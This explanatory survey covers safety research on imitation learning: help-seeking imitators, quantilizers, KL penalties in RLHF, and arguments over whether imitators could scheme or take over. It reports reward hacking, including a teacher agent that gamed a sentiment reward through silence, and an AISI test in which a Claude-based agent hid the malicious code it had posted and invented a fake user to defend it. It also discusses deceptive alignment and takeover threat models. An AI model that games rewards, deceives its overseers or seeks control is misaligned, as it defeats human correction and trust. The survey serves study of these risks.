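Here the bound on queries depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With n numbers and T steps, it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving constants aside, the bound on the share of steps with a query falls to one half after 2^(2n+2) steps, which is 16 for n = 1, about four million for n = 10, and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ for n = 100. Language models represent a piece of text with thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that starting from a set of recorded examples would help considerably, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

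An imitator that starts from recordings may have nobody to ask once it is in use. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider one that can stop but cannot ask for help. It has full recordings of an expert in one environment, but has to act in another where the same actions may have different effects. From the new environment, it has recordings of the situations the expert went through, but not of the expert's actions. Dashcam videos from a new city, for example, show where the cars went but not how the drivers moved the wheel.

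Their algorithm picks one policy that fits the full recordings and a small group of others, called validators, that fit them equally well. The imitator follows the first policy as long as every validator agrees and stops at the first disagreement. A small group is enough because of a symmetry. Suppose someone draws 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. The challenger is no more likely than any validator to be the first to disagree with the imitator, so the chance that it disagrees before any validator does is at most 1%. Goel and colleagues use this to show that a suitable way of choosing validators always exists, even though nobody knows which policy is the expert's.

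The number of recordings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible policies, divided by the square of the allowed error. For half a million policies that never act at random and an allowed error of 0.1, that is about 1,300 recordings, before constants and smaller factors. When policies do act at random, they can differ slightly at every step without any single step looking alarming, so the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total gets too large. Goel and colleagues also extend the method to experts who match none of the available policies, with guarantees that weaken gradually as the mismatch grows. Cohen and colleagues had assumed that the expert matches one of the policies, an assumption called realizability, and left relaxing it for later work.

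The logarithm doesn't refute Christiano's argument that the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Goel and colleagues allow a small average error. Recordings can't reveal a disagreement that arises only in situations too rare to appear in them, and a malign hypothesis could misbehave only in those situations.

Stopping also has to be safe. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and pulls over in a blizzard. This works for one car with somewhere to pull over. In 2021, Christiano had listed as an open problem what would happen if all the well-behaved AI systems stopped to wait for help at the same time. If a blizzard stopped every car in a city, ambulances could get stuck behind them.

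## Optimizing within limits set by an imitator

Even an imitator that asks for help at all the right moments is no better at the job than its demonstrator. Several researchers have therefore looked for designs in which a system optimizes a score but has to stay close to what a person would do. One of these, the KL penalty, became a standard part of training language models.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2015 paper for MIRI. The quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of q, a fraction the designers choose. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 this is plain imitation, and as q shrinks it gets closer to maximization.

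In the sales representative example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take 10,000 replies that she might write to the same email, rank them by expected revenue, and send one of the top 100 at random.

Suppose each action a has a base probability p(a) and a hidden cost c(a) that the score leaves out. The cost can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer takes each action in the top set with probability p(a)/q and never takes any other, so

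expected cost = Σ (over the top set) [p(a)/q] c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ (over all actions) p(a) c(a)

The inequality holds because the sum on the right has all the terms on the left plus some others that can't be negative. The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected cost of following the base distribution.

If an accident has a cost of 1 and its absence a cost of 0, the expected cost is the accident's probability. If the person causes the accident once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if all the actions that cause the accident are in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such limit, because if one of those actions scores highest, it takes that action every time.

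The bound holds for every possible hidden cost, so nobody has to know in advance what the accident will be. Ryan Carey goes through Taylor's proofs in *When to use quantilization*. If a system makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, the bound fails, because all of the hidden cost might come from that action. Among systems that respect the limit, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score, because it makes the highest-scoring actions as likely as the limit allows.

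A developer can easily build something similar by drawing 100 replies from an imitator and sending the one with the highest score. A harmful reply can be sent only if it is among the 100, so the probability of sending one is at most 100 times the probability of drawing one in a single try.

### Where the guarantee runs out

A factor of 100 is a lot when the person's own behavior is only fairly good. If the representative lies in one reply out of 200 and lies bring in the most revenue, the quantilizer lies half the time. If she lies in one out of 100, it may lie every time.

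The guarantee also covers only one decision. According to MIRI's summary of the paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an accident requires ten unusual actions in a row, and the person takes each one 1% of the time. The person would take all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each is also the best-scoring action at its step, a quantilizer that chooses afresh from the top 1% every time is certain to take all ten.

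One could apply the rule once, to whole ten-step plans. This restores the factor of 100, but spread over ten steps, it is only a factor of about 1.6 per step. On long tasks, such a system would be hardly more selective than an imitator.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. Kosoy found that if the hidden cost is a penalty that adds up step by step, the best cautious policy exists and takes a computer only moderately longer to find than the ordinary best policy. An accident that depends on a particular combination of steps doesn't fit this assumption unless the description of the situation includes the earlier steps.

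The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose the person's rare disasters are offset by equally rare windfalls, so that the expected hidden cost is zero. A quantilizer might keep the disasters and drop the windfalls, and its expected cost would then exceed a hundred times the person's, which is still zero. Carey concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. He thinks this assumption fits a fully general, autonomous task, where actions have complicated long-term effects. Whether quantilizers are useful for narrower tasks was, in his view, an open question that needed experiments.

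Finally, someone has to supply the base distribution. If a learned imitator supplies it and gives the accident a probability of one in a thousand when the correct figure is one in a million, the upper limit on the accident's probability at q = 0.01 rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Log loss penalizes that mistake by only about 0.001 nats per decision.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a base model and a reward model, which learns to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high rewards but subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If r(x) is the reward for a text x, π₀ the base model and π the model in training, the aim is to maximize

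E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E averages over texts that π writes and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the aim, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*.

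Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the single highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would be a bad result even if the reward were perfect, since nobody wants a model that can write only one thing. The paper interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior.

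This reading is exact in the simple case where β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader would find the text acceptable. The factor exp(r(x)) is then that probability, and π* is the base model conditioned on the reader's approval. One could sample from π* by having the base model write texts until the reader accepts one. The resulting model still imitates people who happen to write acceptable texts.

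With β = 0.1, the same formula raises the probability of approval to the tenth power. This is like requiring ten independent readers to approve, except that all ten judgments come from one reward model and so share the same mistakes. The table shows the effect on three invented replies.

| Reply | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 76.5% | 2.4% | 0.0002% |
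| Good | 1 | 9.9% | 22.9% | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| Fools the reward model | 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 58.6% | 99.6% |

The model still behaves much like the base model at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it nearly always fools the reward model. Both can be called Bayesian updates because the algebra is the same, but the second is a maximizer for practical purposes. The Bayesian reading is therefore less reassuring when β is small.

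Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works more because of the penalty than because of the reward. Maximizing reward without the penalty makes models repetitive and less fluent, while a method that fits a model to a target distribution without maximizing a reward gets results comparable to RLHF's. They acknowledge that a language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem the Bayesian reading does not fix.

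A KL limit is also much looser than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it might take 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it can stay at 4.6 nats even when the ratio for one action is far above 100. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could cause the one-in-a-million accident 38% of the time.

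### Why a learned imitator is a weak restraint

The base model only approximates the people it learned from. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of the designers of the imitator that asks for help, studied this problem with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the person it imitates.

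The simplest case follows from the asymmetry of KL divergence. Suppose an imitator takes some action 5% of the time and the person never takes it. Log loss barely penalizes this mistake. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and halves a policy's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Choose any event E that has never happened. For every program on the list, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for a way to get a high score. The second program is longer by at most

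Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d

bits. K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the score, u is a number that tells the search when a policy is good enough, and d is a constant for the remaining code.

Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't distinguish them. The programs that switch therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight when E happens. An agent that switches to pursuing the score at that point has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 20, a KL budget of 14 nats would allow the switch. The switch adds this divergence only once, however long the agent goes on acting afterwards, and the agent can save its whole budget for E by imitating until then.

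The theorem applies even if the demonstrator would never behave this way, and more training data barely helps. With more data, the simplest event that has not yet occurred needs a longer description, but in the long run that length grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For example, reaching step one million is a new event with a very short description.

In the 2021 dispute over inner optimizers, the worry was that a malign hypothesis might gain enough weight to control the imitator. Here, the hypotheses that switch can have a tiny weight, and an imitator that only samples from its predictions would almost never follow them. Reward training makes them dangerous because it searches for behavior that scores well and uses little of the allowed KL divergence.

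The theorem shows that a policy with a nearly maximal score fits within a modest budget. To conclude that the agent is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that nearly maximal scores are dangerous, for instance because the surest way to keep a reward high is to take control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy. The ideal imitator is impossible to run, so the theorem's relevance to real models depends on whether they too avoid assigning very low probability to simple behavior in unfamiliar situations.

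Switching to total variation distance, the measure under which the block-stacking robot's options tied, would make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that when this distance is limited, only actions that maximize the score become more likely, even if the imitator copies the person perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action the imitator gives zero probability.

### The teacher who said nothing

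To see whether real models have the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues set up conversations in which the agent wrote a teacher's lines and the base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote a student's. A small sentiment classifier rated each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

The agent also started from Mixtral, with a limit on how far it could diverge from Mixtral over the whole conversation. The researchers had first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy that scored well enough, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built in a hard limit of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

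With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated this as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silent turns are short, so the teacher could collect this reward many times in one conversation. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to move toward silence. In both cases, the teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, as we would expect from the theorem.

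A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in about one conversation in 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often people behave this way, and reward training exploited the error.

They then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations and choose the better one.

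| Comparison | First judged better | Second judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 17.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total divergence halves the divergence allowed per token, but it did not make the teacher behave more normally. Silence was about as common as before in the 10-nat runs and more common in the 20-nat runs, since the agent had already used the divergence needed to switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

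The experiment covered only one task, with a crude reward, and the researchers left out one of their seven agents because it had learned too little. It also didn't test whether high-scoring strategies are simple in general, as the theory claims, because silence would be a simple strategy under any reward. It does show that a real base model can allow a permanent switch, at little penalty, to behavior that its human sources would rarely show.

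### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its top models assigns it. If one of those models is the true model of the demonstrator, this probability is never higher than the demonstrator's. KL(agent‖imitator) goes up when the imitator's probabilities go down, so the agent's divergence from the demonstrator can't exceed its divergence from the imitator. A budget of 10 nats then keeps the agent within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

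Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". An ordinary imitator gives some probability to actions it can't rule out, which the agent can exploit. With the cautious imitator, no finite budget lets the agent take an action the person never would.

The agent may then find that no action is permitted and have to stop or ask the demonstrator. The proposal also has all the difficulties of the cautious imitator, including the assumption that the true demonstrator is on the list and the lack of a practical way to run it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the likely explanations.

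The rule also limits what a system can do. To find a cure for malaria, a system may have to try things that no researcher would think of, and the rule doesn't distinguish these from a seizure of power. The block-stacking robot ran into the same problem. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for systems that are moderately better than people and don't cause catastrophes.

### How far training has moved toward reward

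These limits matter more as developers rely more on reward. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods for training a model after it has learned to predict text. Only one of them, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. RLHF rewards what people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses checks such as whether a program runs.

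According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, the improvement came from work after pretraining, mainly more reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported in February that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. The coding company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 took more computing power than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). That figure is for one company's model, and the balance may be different at the largest laboratories.

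Reinforcement learning still starts from a model trained by imitation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of computing power between pretraining, where the model learns to imitate text, and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, most of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning can't make up for a weak base model. The best share for reinforcement learning rises as the budget grows and the base model gets stronger.

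For the larger models in that study, reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and sometimes lowered it slightly. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, much as the formula for π* reweights a base model. But reweighting is not evidence of safety, because the silent teacher also changed only through reweighting.

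In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (October 2026), Hu, Ward and colleagues noted that developers' own reports on recent frontier models show reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, this also prevented cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. Unlike the KL penalty, this method removes particular lessons and leaves the model free to move away from the base model in other ways.

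### Christiano's warning

Christiano treated maximization as a fallback for when copying fails, and he later helped invent RLHF. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

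Part of the reason is the way developers now train models. Christiano and Hinton warned that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano added that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they infer the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Better grading can therefore help only to a limited extent. In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he expected fixes for reward hacking and better graders to work for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

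His main example came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and invented a second user to argue that the code was reasonable. People use fake accounts this way too, so a model trained on internet text gives the tactic some probability before any reward training begins. Neither a KL penalty nor the "mightn't" rule would reliably exclude it, because both permit what the demonstrators sometimes do.

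## Could a very good imitator of humans still be dangerous?

People sometimes lie, cheat and break into computers, so a faithful copy of them will too. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) ask whether a very advanced system trained only to imitate people might do something much worse, taking control of humanity so completely that nobody could resist, and then causing or allowing human extinction. They think it very probably wouldn't.

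Their main argument is that an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, whereas a system that gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who did would accept human extinction.

An imitator can score well on log loss and still make rare mistakes that no person would make. Suppose one in every million of its decisions is such a mistake. At a billion decisions a day, that is a thousand mistakes. But taking over the world would require a long series of actions that all serve one plan. If it took just ten of these mistakes in a row, and they were independent, the chance from any given starting point would be 10⁻⁶⁰. The main danger would therefore have to come from something that makes the errors work together, rather than from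 random error. Opponents of the simple argument have proposed several candidates, and Cohen and Hutter restate six of them and reply to each.

### A process that directs attention

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that even an oracle needs goals. Applied to imitation, the argument is that predicting a person very well may require choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices has the goal of predicting accurately. More computers would help it do that, so it would try to seize them.

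Cohen and Hutter consider how such a process would model the effects of its choices. Suppose it is helping to predict the sales representative's next email, and it chooses between rereading the client's complaint and rereading the price list. In every past case, the choice affected only the rest of the calculation, which ended when the prediction came out. A simple model would cover only that calculation. To plan a seizure of computers, the process would need a more complicated model, in which its choices also change the outside world. It has never observed such an effect, so it has no reason to prefer the complicated model.

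The process already has a detailed model of Earth, including the computer it runs on, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this model covers what the computer actually does. Choosing between actions also requires predicting what would happen if the process did something else, and that requires an extra connection between its possible actions and its model of Earth.

This argument is convincing for a process trained to make short predictions from recorded data. Its strength depends on how much complexity the extra connection adds, which Cohen and Hutter don't estimate. That addition might be small next to a detailed model of Earth. The argument also weakens if the process can run web searches or rent more computing power and learn from the results, because its choices then have visible effects on the outside world. Yudkowsky's oracle gathered information and rewrote its own code, so the reply addresses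 a narrower argument than his.

### A planner inside the copy

In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that if a system can simulate a person doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal, then the ability to do those things is somewhere inside it.

Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator could have the ability to plan but deny that this ability would be dangerous by itself. A planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions, and a description of what those actions do. If the imitator is predicting a manager who wants some computers built, the planner inside it may work out which emails to send and which payments to make. The imitator then uses this plan to estimate what the manager will type next, without sending any emails. Calculating a plan would carry it out only if the planned actions were to write certain values into the imitator's own memory, and imitating a manager never requires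 such a plan.

If developers connect the imitator to real email and bank accounts, its output affects the world. It then does what the manager would have done, as intended, so its safety depends on the manager.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't extend to reward training, which could direct the same planner toward another goal. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term an extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators. Developers now usually add reward training after imitation, so the argument covers base models but not most of the assistants and agents built from them.

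In his short 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn the wrong kind of planning. A good imitator of human decisions should learn something close to the process that produces them, including the planning, but it probably won't learn that process exactly. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the imitator learns a version without the limit. Krueger later explained that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning.

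Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores a model on all the data. A shop owner ordering stock for the coming month acts differently from one who would do anything to maximize sales over the next century. The second would borrow every dollar available and try to control the suppliers. Real owners don't do this, so a model that plans without that one-month limit constantly makes bad predictions. A model that plans like a person in most situations and without limits in a few is also more complicated than one that always plans like a person.

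This works when the two kinds of planning lead to different actions in the data, but sometimes they don't. An owner who would be satisfied with ten shops may act exactly like one who would never be satisfied, as long as both have only two. If few people in the data ever reached their limit, the imitator has little evidence of the limit, and a model without it is simpler. Krueger's example included limits of this kind, which the reply doesn't treat separately. But he was unsure how much the problem mattered. He wrote that the errors might be fairly harmless, and that designers might be able to restrict the imitator to models that don't plan.

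### Continuing a story about a superintelligence

In a 2022 short story about an AI takeover, Gwern Branwen suggests another possibility, which Branwen considers worth discussing but not likely. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, a model trained on human text comes to treat its own recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. In such stories the AI usually takes over the world, so the model continues the story by doing the same.

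They doubt that a model would reach this belief unless the text it was given really began such a story. Someone could supply such text on purpose, as happened with ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent told to destroy humanity. But the people who write these stories don't know how to take over the world. A novelist can write that the AI copied itself to a thousand servers without affecting any real server. Even if the novelist typed the character's commands into a real terminal, the plan would be no better than the novelist could devise, and the same is true of an accurate imitation of the novelist.

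The reply is strong against a takeover but weaker against smaller harms, because people do know how to write working malware, and a story can include some. It also relies on people having written the text. As more of the internet comes from AI systems, a model that reads what looks like the log of an AI's actions may be right to conclude that an AI wrote it, and a human author's limits then no longer apply. (Researchers have since tested how training text about AI affects a model's behavior.)

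### The malign universal prior

Christiano's 2016 argument, the strangest of the six, concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. This prior covers every program that could have produced the data and, as before, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Christiano argued that the prior might be malign, meaning that much of its weight might go to programs containing intelligent beings who want to manipulate whoever relies on the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes the argument that many programs will contain agents with preferences, and that those agents will try to influence the prior and be able to do so.

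Suppose the predictor is learning what a certain person types. An honest program has to specify the laws of physics and the location of that person's keyboard in the universe. The laws may have a short description, but the location needs a long one because the universe contains so many places.

Another program describes a different simple universe, runs it until intelligent life has spread through it, and takes its output from some part of that universe. Christiano thinks the description could be very short. A Turing machine, a simple idealized computer, might need only two to four internal states to produce a world that can support life.

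The inhabitants discover that their universe is a short program, so whatever it outputs has weight in the universal prior. They consider which worlds contain someone who uses the prior to make important decisions, pick one at random, and write out the data a predictor in that world would be receiving. Usually the data match nothing. But if they happen to pick the person at the keyboard, their program has predicted everything correctly so far and has gained weight. They can then make one false prediction when it helps them most, for example that the person types the code for an AI that serves the inhabitants.

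Even if only one such civilization in a hundred tries this, the description of a program in which it happens grows by only about seven bits. The inhabitants also have an advantage over the honest program because they consider only places where someone is making an important decision, while the honest program has to single out the keyboard from every place in the universe, including the insides of stars.

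Cohen and Hutter reply that a program could have this advantage without any inhabitants, because it could choose directly from the same range of important worlds as the beings do. It wouldn't have to describe a second universe where life evolves and acquires motives, so it would contain nobody who wanted to make a false prediction. The beings also have to pick the right world and the right keyboard by luck, which takes as many bits for them as for the direct program. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

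The dispute is then about how long the direct program is. "Important" is a short word, but defining it may take a lot of code, whereas intelligent beings can work out for themselves which decisions matter. In an online exchange with Christiano in 2021, Cohen guessed how many bits each part would take.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate, in bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings appear | 18 |
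| The output starts only after they appear | 18 |
| They guess correctly how the output is read from their universe | 40 |
| They decide to write out data from important worlds | 15 |
| They decide to make a false prediction | 5 |
| **Total with the beings** | **96** |
| **A program that picks important worlds directly** | **30** |

These figures give the direct program 2⁶⁶ times as much weight, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, but they are very uncertain. For the third row alone, Cohen thought there was only a 50% chance that his estimate would fall between 18 and 150 bits after another hour's work.

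The third row is hard to estimate because the beings cannot see their universe's output. Cohen considered a machine with 80 instructions for writing output, each with three possible settings, which gives 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) combinations. Nothing inside the universe is evidence for which one is correct. Christiano answered that the beings could try many channels at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern. The honest program also requires a complicated rule to read one particular device. He supposed, for example, that one rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ picks out a given camera on Earth, while one in 2⁶⁰⁰ picks out the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control.

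Christiano also suggested replacing the first three rows with a single program that searches many universes for signals planted by their inhabitants. Cohen agreed that this would save a good deal. He first guessed that searching for such signals and searching for important data would differ by at most 8 to 15 bits. Christiano thought the signals would be much easier to find. He also noted that the fourth and fifth rows together imply that only about one civilization in a million would try the scheme, which he found surprisingly low. Nobody can measure any of these quantities, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about the lengths of unwritten programs.

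*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains why a skeptic came to partly accept the argument. One reason is that the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is a physical object inside the world it predicts. We expect anything that makes predictions to run on a brain or a computer, so we aren't surprised that its data come from an inhabited planet. The universal prior assigns this a much lower probability than we do, so it may give too much weight to an explanation that involves beings who look for decision-makers.

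The essay also quotes a version by Wei Dai that makes the beings look stronger. In it, a civilization in a universe with the same physics as ours builds a trillion copies of our world, each containing tiny hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Describing any one copy takes about as many bits as describing the original, so together the copies far outweigh it. Each crucial moment that passes normally is evidence against the copies in which the machines would have interfered then. But the civilization can stop those copies and start new ones that match everything seen so far.

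The essay answers that moments simple enough to single out become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to interfere, though this could take many years. The argument that the universal prior is malign also works only if the other universe is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early, and has enormous computing resources, and if its inhabitants care about worlds they can never visit. The essay concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed but that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

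*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more basic problem that no being inside a program can use the universal prior, or simulate someone else using it, because it can't be computed. Christiano answered in the exchange with Cohen that nobody has to compute it. The predictor and the beings can both reason about it approximately, as people reason about infinite sets. But then the beings influence only predictors that reason about them well enough for the beings' behavior to make a difference.

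No trained network comes close to being able to run a universe until life evolves in it, since a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself considers the argument possibly but not probably correct for the advanced systems people will build.

In the discussion of *Changing my mind*, one commenter proposed keeping only programs below a certain length and running time. The predictor's total error would still be limited, but a limit of 100 bits allows five mistakes in which it gives the truth a probability of one in a million, since each adds about 20 bits. Another commenter pointed out that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe, which takes far too much computation to run. The best remaining program might then be a general-purpose learner with goals of its own. It could wait before acting on them, like the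 malign hypotheses in Cohen and Christiano's dispute over how many queries such hypotheses would require.

### An imitator that waits

A learner with its own goals could arise inside a network even if no other universes were involved. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers didn't intend, behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal, and pursues it once the model is in use. They argued only that this could happen. Their examples were reinforcement learning agents, so Cohen and Hutter had to work out a version of the argument for imitators before they could answer it.

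They compare two networks. The first estimates what a person would do and outputs that estimate. The second contains an agent that knows it is a program running on a machine on Earth. The agent also knows that its outputs during training determine how its parameters change and that its later outputs will affect the world, so it gives the humanlike answer throughout training. Both networks get the same log loss on the training data, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

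Cohen and Hutter first question the second network's beliefs. Training favors an agent inside a network only if the agent helps predict the next action. Such an agent can treat its world as ending when the calculation ends, because nothing later affects whether the prediction was right. It also doesn't need to regard later versions of the network as itself. Existing planning programs work without representing which part of the world they are, and physics alone doesn't determine which part an agent should consider itself to be. An agent that believes its world continues and that later versions of the network are itself is more complicated than one without these beliefs, and so less likely to appear.

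This argument is persuasive for an imitator trained only on a sales representative's emails, but less so for a model trained on the internet, where many pages explain how developers train language models. To predict those pages well, the model has to learn the facts that the deceptive agent needs. Knowing how networks are trained is still different from choosing outputs with one's own training in mind, but a model with that knowledge is closer to doing so than the email imitator is. Current models can often tell when someone is testing them, but they have also had reward training, so they don't show that imitation alone would lead a model to act on such knowledge.

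The other reply concerns how training changes parameters. The second network must contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent only has to approve that part's answer every time. Cohen and Hutter write that a rock could do that. Training should therefore replace the agent with a fixed "yes" and use its parameters for something helpful, such as spotting exceptions. The agent can't prevent this, because it can only approve the humanlike answer or reject it. Rejecting it would make the prediction worse, and training would then change the agent.

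The agent might share its parameters with the part that imitates. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist in a recording. If training continues with pictures only, the shared parameters keep adjusting to the pictures, and the network gradually loses its ability to recognize artists. An agent's ability to do anything except approve should fade in the same way.

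How quickly this happens may depend on how firmly the agent approves. In a simple model, let g be the strength of its approval, from 0 to 1, and let p be the probability that the imitating part gives to the person's actual action. Suppose the agent's own plan gives that action no chance. The network's probability for the action is then gp. Suppose also that g is set by an internal number z, through the formula commonly used for such switches:

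g = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Log loss pushes on z with a strength equal to the slope of ln(gp), which is 1 − g. The push is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.00005 at z = 10, where it favors even firmer approval. Log loss therefore puts almost no direct pressure on an agent that always approves. The agent may still disappear if training repurposes its parameters, or if developers use weight decay, a common method that shrinks parameters that aren't helping. But a large network with spare capacity might keep it for a long time.

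Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this reply isn't conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built. Their argument about how the agent would arise is stronger. In reinforcement learning, even a crude planner can earn some reward, so training favors developing and improving one. In pure imitation, the imitating part already produces the answers, and a half-formed agent that only approves them adds nothing. The most likely way for an agent to arise anyway would be to start out as something useful, such as the process that directs attention.

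### What people would do with overwhelming power

Even if all six arguments fail, the simple argument has a weakness. One critic, who agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, pointed out in an online discussion that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. Nobody knows what people would do if they could, so their record is weak evidence about an imitator that could. An earlier comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a similar concern, that people may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances and so may imitations of them.

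A defender of the paper replied that people usually gain power slowly and that most lose interest in more money once they have plenty. A good imitator would share these habits, and many imitators would keep one another in check. The defender thought very few people would want $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. The critic would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take it, assuming they could keep it and spend it. The critic thought imitators are probably safe because they won't become extremely powerful, but that relying on this limit is a poor long-run plan.

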